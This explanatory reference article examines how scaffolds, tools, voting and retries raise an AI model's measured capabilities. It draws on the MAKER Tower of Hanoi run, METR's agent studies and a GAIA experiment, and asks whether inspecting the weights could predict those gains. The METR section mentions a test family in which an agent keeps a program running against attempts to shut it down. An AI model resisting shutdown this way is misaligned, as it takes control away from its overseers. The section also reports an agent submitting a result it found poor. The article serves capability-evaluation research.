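# What scaffolds and tools add to an AI model's measured capabilities, and whether inspecting the model could foresee it

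## What a model score measures and what a scaffold adds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers, government institutes and outside researchers test what it can do, for example whether it can repair software, break into a computer network or work on a project for hours without help. The results help companies decide whether and how to release it. In most of these tests, and in most products, another program writes the model's prompts, runs commands for it, keeps its notes and controls when it stops. This program is called a scaffold or, in much of the literature, a harness. The same model can score very differently with a different scaffold.

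That complicates any judgement made before release. A developer can test a model only in the scaffolds that exist at the time, but customers and attackers will keep building new ones for as long as the model is in use. To estimate what the model could do in those, an assessor has to know how much scaffolds tend to add and whether examining the model alone can help predict that gain.

### One bug fix, step by step

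Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold combines this request with standing instructions and a description of every available tool, then sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. A model can only produce text, so the scaffold runs the command after checking that its permissions allow it. The scaffold then adds the result (three failures) to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

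The model's next output contains requests to read auth.ts and its test file. The scaffold fetches both and calls the model again. The model then outputs requests to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. Its last output is a sentence reporting the fix, and the scaffold stops because there is no tool request.

The model chose to run the tests before and after its edit, and it chose which files to read, what to change, and when to finish. Whoever built or configured the scaffold chose which tools the model could ask for, which requests would go through, how much of each result came back, and how long the session could last. These choices can decide the outcome. One setting caps the number of rounds in which the model may use tools, and Anthropic's page notes that a cap of two would have ended this session before the edit. A test with that cap would have recorded a failure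 even though the model could fix the bug.

The model keeps nothing between calls. It samples each answer afresh, as *Phronix* (2026) describes, and its only memory of earlier calls is what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every call resends the whole conversation, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

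Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this in symbols. Let s_t be the full state of the work at step t, and c(s_t) the part of it that the scaffold shows the model. The model, with weights θ, then draws an action:

a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )

The scaffold carries out the action, observes the result and computes the next state, s_(t+1). The model never has access to s_t itself. A test score is therefore a function, B(M, H), of the model M and the scaffold H. Zhang and colleagues also attribute adaptation and error recovery to the scaffold alone, which seems too strong. In the auth.ts session, the model's output triggered the second test run, and Anthropic reports that Claude typically tries another approach when the scaffold rejects a tool request. However, a model can recover from an error only if its input contains evidence of it.

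### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The components that a scaffold builder can alter without touching the model are these:

- The prompt. Before Codex passes on a user's request, it adds messages about which folders the agent may write to, when to ask permission, the current directory and any standing instructions, as Bolin lists.
- The tools, and the form they take. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, a file viewer that shows at most 100 lines, a search command that returns at most 50 hits, and an editor that discards a change if it breaks the syntax. It solved 18 per cent of 300 bug-fixing tasks, against 11 per cent with a plain command line. Tools can also do harm. When the researchers offered a search that showed hits one at a time, as editors for humans do, the model tended to page through every one of them,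 and it did worse than with no special search tool.
- Memory and context handling. A model can take in only so much text per call (its context window), so in a long session the scaffold has to drop or summarise something. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch to match an existing one. Compressing the history cost two strong models 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it threw away requirements that the agent needed later.
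- The budget, in tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write), steps, hours or money. Yang and colleagues cut each task off at four dollars. Hu and colleagues lowered ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save cost. Both are reasonable decisions for a research group, and neither would bind a well-funded user.
- Retries. The scaffold of Yang and colleagues answers a malformed command with an error message and asks again until a valid one arrives.
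- Selection among attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. It rises with k, but a user only benefits if something, such as a test suite or a majority vote, can pick out the good attempt.
- Helper agents. The scaffold starts a second copy of the model with an empty history, hands it part of the job and passes only its report back. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, helpers designed for the task gave the largest gain of any single component, while general-purpose helpers lowered the score.

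A scaffold is easy to change. In *Harness^2* (2026), each of the scaffold's eight components is a file, and improving the agent means editing those files. Anyone who can send the model prompts can do this without access to its weights.

Fine-tuning is different because it continues the model's training on new examples, which changes the weights. *SIA* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines the scaffold as every fixed part of the agent other than the weights, and describes a system that updates both. But developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). A new model may therefore do unprompted what an older model needed a scaffold to do, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that a gain measured on one generation will hold for the next.

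### Assessing the model alone

A model-level assessment estimates a model's capability with little scaffolding, either through light testing or by inspecting the network's internals.

Light testing means a prompt, a response and a rule for grading it, perhaps with a few simple tools. It is quick and easy to repeat. With a fuller scaffold, the result no longer measures the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the scaffold and model working together.

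Training sets a network's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, which then stay fixed. When text comes in, the network combines it with the weights layer by layer. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations, which differ for every input. One run from input to a prediction of the next token is a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token from the prediction, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 forward passes. Agents need far more. In the minimal scaffold of Hu and colleagues, the model Qwen3.7-Max wrote about 47,000 tokens per ProgramBench task, over about 104 steps. The input to later forward passes depended on command results that did not exist when the task began, so no examination of the first pass could have included them.

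Inspecting a model might reveal an ability that the model is not using. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe a definition of capability that would allow this. Under this definition, a model can add if some circuit inside it (a connected part of the network's computation) performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active in a given test. They caution that technical problems with finding circuits limit the idea in practice.

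It is hard to show through testing that a model lacks an ability. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it misinterpreted the task, or because safety training suppresses the behaviour, and the score looks the same in all these cases. Better prompting or fine-tuning often brings out abilities that earlier tests missed, but Anwar and colleagues note that failing to bring out an ability does not prove it is missing.

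Elicitation is the name for any such effort to get a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the distance between what an assessment measured and the best that available methods would have achieved with the same model. For scaffolds alone, in the notation above:

gap = max_H B(M, H) − B(M, H_test)

where H ranges over the scaffolds that people could build with known methods, and H_test is the one the assessor used. The second term is a measurement. The first is not, since nobody can try every scaffold, so any gap that somebody reports is a lower bound. It also grows after the assessment is over, as methods improve.

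### Revealed, composed and supplied gains

When a new scaffold raises a model's score, the added successes can come from three sources. The names for these sources are working terms coined for this reference.

A gain counts as revealed if the model could already do the task but something prevented it. For example, a model might work out the right fix for auth.ts but write its edit command in the wrong format. A scaffold that reports the format error and prompts the model again turns this failure into a success without giving the model any information about the bug.

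A gain is composed if the model could do each step and the scaffold joined them up. Hu and colleagues describe a ProgramBench task in which the agent had to recreate jq, a command-line program for handling data. In the minimal scaffold the model sent 133 trial inputs to the original program, and its own version passed 25 per cent of the tests. In their fuller scaffold, which had helpers for studying the original's behaviour, comparing outputs and reviewing the result, it made 43 trials and passed 68 per cent. Trying inputs, writing code and running checks were all things the model did either way. The scaffold changed how much of each it did and in what order. (This is a single case, which the researchers picked as an illustration.)

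A gain is supplied if the ability came from outside the model. One of the tools in Bolin's account of Codex fetches weather forecasts. No model's weights contain next week's weather, but with the tool a model can answer a question about it.

What an inspection could find depends on the source of the gain. For a revealed gain, the whole ability is already in the weights, at least in principle, but it is hard to recognise. For a supplied gain, there is little to find beyond a general readiness to call tools and use what they return, which nearly every current model has. Composed gains fall in between. An inspector might find the parts, but would have to know which ones to look for, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that an accurate breakdown is available for many of the capabilities people care about. Small differences in the parts also matter a lot, because the success rates of the steps multiply.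 If ten steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that it is no longer clear whether some prompts reveal an existing capability or induce a new one. They discuss a model that can add but cannot multiply until the prompt explains exhaustively, with worked examples, how to multiply by repeated addition. It could be said that the prompt composed additions the model could already do, or that it supplied the procedure. They call for theoretical work to separate the two and suggest borrowing from information theory. Roughly, the idea is to look at how much of the solution the scaffold supplied. An error message such as "invalid format, try again" contains none of it. In contrast, when Gemini 1.5 learned to translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, most of what it needed was in the teaching material in its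 prompt, a case they also cite. The multiplication prompt falls somewhere between these two, and there is no agreed way to measure where.

They mainly worry that evaluators will credit the model with too much. When judging risk, crediting it with too little is at least as worrying. If a few pages of text can give a model an ability, the absence of that ability from its weights is little reassurance.

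Credit is just as hard to divide when the scaffold includes tools. Anwar and colleagues mention the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a team with their average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. If a model solves 40 per cent of tasks alone and 60 per cent with a scaffold, and the scaffold solves nothing without a model, the model gets 50 points and the scaffold 10. This divides the result fairly, but the split would be the same whether the extra 20 points came from a reworded prompt or from a tool that did the whole job, so it doesn't show what was in the weights. Anwar and colleagues leave open which method of attribution, if any, suits these systems.

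Two questions remain, and answering them takes measured cases as well as definitions. The first is how large the gains from better scaffolds have been, including those that were close to zero. The second is whether anyone inspecting the network's internals could have predicted those gains before they appeared in the model's behaviour.

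## A puzzle of a million steps, solved by splitting and voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small, cheap language model make 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle. Models working alone at the time made a mistake within a few hundred moves. Most of the improvement came from scaffolding outside the model's weights, and it is unusually easy to analyze because a few short formulas account for the result.

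### The puzzle, and how models fail at it alone

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

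Apple researchers had used the puzzle to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but its success rate collapsed as the stack grew. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the collapse came at about the same point. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a similar collapse with ten disks and a different algorithm in the prompt. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the first 22 of 127 moves right in a seven-disk puzzle and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It wrote some 40 more moves from an illegal position, then claimed that every disk was on the last peg.

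The models did seem to know the method. In preliminary tests, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked four leading models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the Tower of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out a very long series of easy steps without an error.

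### One move per call

The scaffold, MAKER, prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, written as three lists of numbers, one per peg. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold copies into a fresh prompt for the next call. Because no prompt includes the full history of the game, earlier mistakes or confusion can't affect the next move as long as the current position is right. But the scaffold doesn't work out the position itself, so if the model writes down a wrong one and the scaffold accepts it, all later moves build on that error.

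The strategy has two rules. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model moves disk 1 one peg clockwise. If it did, the model makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. These rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks. The model only has to identify the top disks, apply the right rule and write out the result. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a plain-language account from the company that employs most of the team, describes the system's focus as "flawless execution of a known plan".

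The prompt supplied all of the planning, but a scaffold could probably have got the strategy from a model. Meyerson and colleagues note that when models aren't given a strategy, this is the one they suggest most often. The Apple researchers had also already given models an algorithm without any benefit, so the gain over those unaided attempts must have come mainly from the rest of the scaffold.

For every move, MAKER asks the model at least three times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match. The scaffold also throws some answers away before counting. It discards any answer longer than 750 tokens, and any that breaks the required format or does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. (It does not check whether the move is legal.)

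In preliminary experiments, long and malformed answers tended to come from confused reasoning. At step 539,011, for example, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. Three moves then seemed legal when the strategy should have left only one, and the model repeated its reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. An earlier version of the scaffold tried to repair malformed answers, but discarding them worked better because a repaired answer often still contained the mistake.

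The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first. Meyerson and colleagues tested it on a random sample of moves and found an error rate of 0.22 per cent. From this they calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, at a projected cost of about $3,500. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors (0.18 per cent), but its projected cost was $9,400. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 got 18 per cent of moves wrong and would have needed a lead of 12 votes, at a projected cost of about $71,000.

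### Why three votes are enough

If a model gets each step right with probability p and has no way to correct errors, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is p^n. At 99.8 per cent accuracy per step, it has about a 13 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks and no realistic chance with twenty.

Now suppose that the scaffold keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes. Assume that the votes are independent of each other and that there is only one wrong answer in the running. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is always (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio must therefore hold between the total chance of a right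 result and the total chance of a wrong one, which gives:

P(step right) = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

The chance of a perfect run is this number to the power n. With p = 0.998 and n = 1,048,575, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 500 | about 2,100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 4.2 | about 1.5% |
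| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 0.008 | about 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 500 times less likely. This is why the jump from k = 2 to k = 3 is so abrupt, and why the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A billion steps at the same accuracy would need k = 4.

Voting depends on splitting the task into small steps. If the model had to produce 10,000 moves per call, only about two answers in a billion would have every move right, even if accuracy did not fall as the text got longer. The scaffold would almost never get the correct answer once, let alone three times. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

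### Retries

A simpler way to use extra attempts is to repeat the whole task until one attempt succeeds. If k now stands for the number of independent tries, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1−p)^k

Pass@k measures the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. An assessor who runs each task once and sees a 5 per cent success rate could badly underestimate what someone with a larger budget would get from the same model.

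The user still needs a way to identify the successful attempt. An attacker guessing passwords knows at once when one works, but someone who asks for 20 legal opinions, only one of them sound, has to work out which one it is. Using a model as the judge may not solve this. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined a scaffold in which a model picks the best of several parallel answers. As the judge, GPT-5 favoured the first four candidates and largely ignored the later ones, which wasted much of the extra work.

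Retries can therefore help even a model that is usually wrong, but only if its answers can be checked. Voting works without a check, as long as the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Without voting, a model that gets 99.8 per cent of steps right would need about 10^912 retries to finish the 20-disk puzzle. Voting would not help a model that gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, because the wrong answer would win almost every vote.

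### Errors with a common cause

Both formulas are for independent attempts with the same odds of success, but real errors often share a cause. If the 5 per cent model always succeeds on one task in 20 and never on the other 19, then 20 tries per task leave its score at 5 per cent instead of raising it to 64. Any mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a result below the formula's if p is the average over the tasks.

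Voting can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the model gets a certain step right only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right from 40 to 23 per cent, and a larger lead lowers it further. Ten such steps among a million would barely change the average error rate, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would probably contain none of them. They would still cut the chance of a perfect run to less than one in a million.

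Meyerson and colleagues looked for this problem by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. At its measured error rate, each run should have had about 22 errors, so it is unlikely that most of them were persistent. The test could not rule out a few steps with persistent errors elsewhere, and the full run had at least one, step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The lists of disks run from bottom to top, and in some answers the model read one list from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where the top disk was disk 2. All of these answers moved disk 13 onto that peg, but some wrote it at one end of the list and some at the other, so the scaffold counted them as two different answers. The right answer still won the vote. Across the run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would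 explain, and discarding long and malformed answers reduced that number.

The method failed on another puzzle that takes far fewer than a million moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested single-move splitting and voting on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces along a line by slides and jumps. The shortest solution takes (n+1)^2 − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the strategy. With 11 pieces a side (143 moves), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 14 per cent of puzzles with splitting alone and 76 per cent with voting added. With 12 a side (168 moves), it solved only 16 per cent, even with voting.

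The reason was how the errors were spread across the steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was 8 per cent or less on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with 12 or more pieces a side, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It usually repeated the same mistake at a given step, so more votes only confirmed it.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy suggests that o4-mini did have the ability to make those moves. When the votes on a step disagree, their scaffold makes the model continue for eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before it, and counts the moves that these longer answers imply for that step. An error may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this change, o4-mini solved all the puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 56 per cent of those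 with 12 and 76 per cent of those with 13. GPT-5.2 also solved some hard steps when it reached them partway through an answer, but failed when the same steps came first. So a test of isolated moves can underestimate a model too. The hard steps also differed a lot from model to model, so a scaffold that uses several models might do better still.

### What one forward pass can compute

Theory explains some of the benefit of working step by step. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions. A forward pass, or single run of the network, goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a fairly small class called TC0, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve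 however long the input gets. The class probably excludes tracking the state of a simple machine through a long series of inputs, and deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the limit shifts if the model may write intermediate steps before it answers. The number of steps matters a great deal:

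- If it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which is a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input.
- If it grows as a polynomial of the length (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

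The proof for finite-state machines resembles MAKER. Each forward pass reads the machine's current state from the last token, looks up the next input symbol, applies the machine's rule and writes the new state as the next token. For a general computer, each token records one change to the computer's memory, and later passes reconstruct the memory's contents from those records. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers that answer immediately inside TC0, and that transformers with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any computer program.

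These results assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs that extra steps help also assume an idealised kind of attention (the mechanism by which one position draws on others), a rule that a position may look at earlier positions but not at itself, and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. The claim that a single pass cannot do certain tasks depends on conjectures that complexity theorists commonly assume but have not proved. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show whether a particular model can handle a particular 20-disk position.

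Merrill and Sabharwal point out that an upper limit applies to every possible set of weights, including trained ones, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. For an assessor, the theory is mainly useful as a warning. Even with a proof that no single pass can do a task, the assessor would know little about what the same model could do in a scaffold that runs it millions of times.

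### What an inspector of the weights could have found

Before MAKER existed, gpt-4.1-mini's weights already contained the ability the scaffold would need, which was to make a single move reliably. Given a position and a rule, the model wrote the correct next position about 998 times in 1,000. Simple tests were enough to establish this, though a study of the activations might have added something. With that rate and the scaffold's design, Meyerson and colleagues could calculate in advance that a lead of three votes would probably work, and it did.

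The same number predicts very little if we don't know the design. The chance of a perfect run is 1.5 per cent or 99 per cent depending on one setting in a program that is separate from the model's weights. The split into single moves, the stored position, the vote counting and (in this run) the strategy all came from outside the model. The gain was mainly composed, with a plan supplied in the prompt.

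The inspector would also have had little reason to treat 99.8 per cent accuracy as a threshold. If errors are independent, any accuracy above one half is sufficient with enough votes. Meyerson and colleagues project that gpt-4.1-nano, which got 36 per cent of moves wrong, could finish the puzzle for about $42,000 if the winning answer had to lead by 29 votes. With so many errors, that projection depends heavily on the errors being independent. To the extent that it holds, a better model would mainly have made the run cheaper.

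The model can also split the problem itself. In preliminary experiments on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini propose ways to break each problem in two, vote on the proposals, solve the pieces and combine the results. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95 per cent of six-digit problems right. An inspector could have looked for the model's ability to divide a problem as well as its ability to solve the parts. The scaffold still ran the loop that called the model, stored the results and counted the votes.

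## Autonomy tests in which a better scaffold helped, and in which it did not

The designers of the Tower of Hanoi scaffold knew every step of the solution in advance, but an agent that has to repair a server or answer an obscure question must work out the steps as it goes. Experiments have produced different results on how much a better scaffold helps such an agent. In March 2024, METR, a research non-profit that tests how much AI models can do without human help, measured a gain of 8 percentage points that could have been due to chance. In February 2026, it found no gain from two scaffolds that developers had tuned for their own models. Four months later, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reported gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model.

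### METR's ladder of agents

In the 2024 study, METR wanted a rough idea of how much more capable a model might become after an evaluation, if its developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, put a modest effort into improving it. It built a ladder of agents on GPT-4 and a shorter one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates changes to the model from changes to the scaffold. The rungs for GPT-4 were:

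- The base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. It ran in a basic scaffold, a loop with a short prompt and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python. The model wrote its actions as plain text, and an example in the prompt showed it how an agent behaves.
- The March 2023 release of GPT-4, and then the June 2023 release, in the same basic scaffold. Both had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions.
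- The June release in a scaffold that used OpenAI's own format for chat messages and tool requests.
- The same release with more tools (for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and looking at images), adjusted prompts and a more robust loop.
- The same again, but with eight proposed actions at every step. A reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs, picked the best of the eight. The researchers made it by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

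The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved solving programming puzzles or fixing broken servers. In one family the agent had to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60 per cent of the weight. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

In the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks and the June release on 30 per cent. That 25-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. Together, the researchers' own additions raised the score from 30 to 38 per cent.

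Those last two scores each had a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points. If they came from independent samples, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points, slightly more than the difference. They came from the same tasks, so this is only a rough guide. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 15 points. METR concluded only that it does not seem easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

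The highest level of scaffolding only loosely counts as leaving the model unchanged. GPT-4's own weights stayed the same, but the reward model added information from thousands of human judgements and roughly doubled the tokens used per step.

The researchers also ran two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and ReAct. AutoGPT was a popular early agent program. ReAct, which they ran in a version built with the LangChain software library, is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than the basic loop with the same model, and the ReAct version did very poorly until the researchers added their own code for handling long outputs and commands that hung. Anyone who had tested GPT-4 only in one of these scaffolds would have underestimated it and later seen an impressive gain from switching to the basic loop, with its two tools.

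METR said its estimates could be too high because it had picked tasks of a difficulty at which it expected these agents to differ, and had kept some task families only because an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had managed some of the tasks. It had also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so the 5 per cent may be too low and the gain from post-training overstated.

Other reasons suggest that the results understate the possible gains. OpenAI's training may have done less to develop dangerous abilities, so these may still be easy to improve, but the tasks did not focus on them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed only a limited kind of training, and someone with full access to the weights might have achieved more. The researchers also left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations.

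### Claude Code and Codex against general scaffolds

By 2026 METR was reporting its results as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, to establish how long each typically takes a human. METR then fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

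METR measures most models in one of two general scaffolds of its own. Some readers suspected that this made the results too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into their products for programmers, Claude Code and Codex, and their models should perform better in those. A METR researcher checked by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and a scaffold called Triframe.

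METR's version of ReAct is a plain loop that takes one action at a time. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. Codex is a plain loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

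With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of bootstrap samples, so each scaffold came out ahead about equally often. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Each bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the real results, with some results appearing several times and others not at all. Repeating the comparison on many such samples shows how easily slightly different results could have reversed the order. Triframe's lead in the other 85.5 per cent of the GPT-5 samples is weak evidence in its favour, short of the 97.5 per cent that the usual test of significance requires. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference between scaffolds.

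The researcher then checked whether the test might have been unfair to the two products. In some runs, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of a stray space or line break, so the researcher rescored them. The token budgets might also have been too small. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold, and Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its limit. A second measurement with 32 million tokens gave almost the same time horizon.

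OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 called GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better at using Codex. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, though a doubling would matter to anyone relying on the result. Earlier trials with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, and with two other Claude models in Claude Code, had not shown major improvements either. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might make Codex and Claude Code moderately better at its tasks.

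Those tasks differ from the products' normal use, in which a person often checks the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report and an offer of further help, though no user was there to read it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed its four-step plan, found that the result was not very good and submitted it anyway. Features that help a programmer may not help an agent working alone, and may even hinder it.

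Two scaffolds with the same average score can also differ on individual tasks. *CORE-Bench* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent on it in two different scaffolds. The results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of this is probably chance, because agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Still, equal averages give little reassurance to an assessor who is worried about one particular dangerous task.

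### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace, an independent researcher, preregistered the GAIA experiment, which means publishing the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that can require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The experiment used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the harder Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

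- ReAct, in the default version from a public collection of AI tests.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one copy of the model writes a short plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third decides whether to accept the answer or ask for another round.
- Planner-executor, in which the model first writes a detailed plan without any tools, and a fresh call to the same model then carries it out.

This came to 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. A software defect ended some of the Claude runs, and the first four columns of figures leave those runs out. The last column counts them as failures. (Gaps are rounded separately.)

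| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap, best to worst | Gap with defect runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

Starace correctly predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on the easier questions. Haiku's was 23, even with the defect runs counted as failures. Starace also predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the defect runs left out, this was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. It was not true on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and concluded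 that the elicitation gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve. On the easier questions, Opus may have been too close to the maximum score for a scaffold to make much difference.

Small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences between scaffolds. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which can never be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds on Level 2 was distinguishable from zero.

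A software defect makes the figure for Opus uncertain. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's programming library did not recognise. This ended some runs in the two planning scaffolds but none in ReAct. On Level 2, it ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with planner-actor-rater and 53 of 258 with planner-executor.

Starace treats 28 points as the corrected gap, which assumes the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. However, the error occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's prompt to save space. This mostly happens in long runs, which probably come from harder questions, so the true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points. Even at 14, planner-actor-rater's advantage over ReAct is larger than chance would explain, with a margin of error from 6 to 22 points.

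A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to navigate page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor. Some of ReAct's disadvantage could have come from clumsy browsing and some from the lack of a plan, and the experiment can't separate the two.

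The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Between them, Opus's gap on Level 2 shrinks to about 1 point, and the differences for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 are also small enough to be chance. Haiku, on the other hand, did 26 points worse with planner-executor, and Gemini did 11 points better with it. On this comparison the rejected prediction looks more plausible, because the weakest Claude model is by far the most sensitive of the three at both levels. (Gemini's 11 points still don't fit the pattern.)

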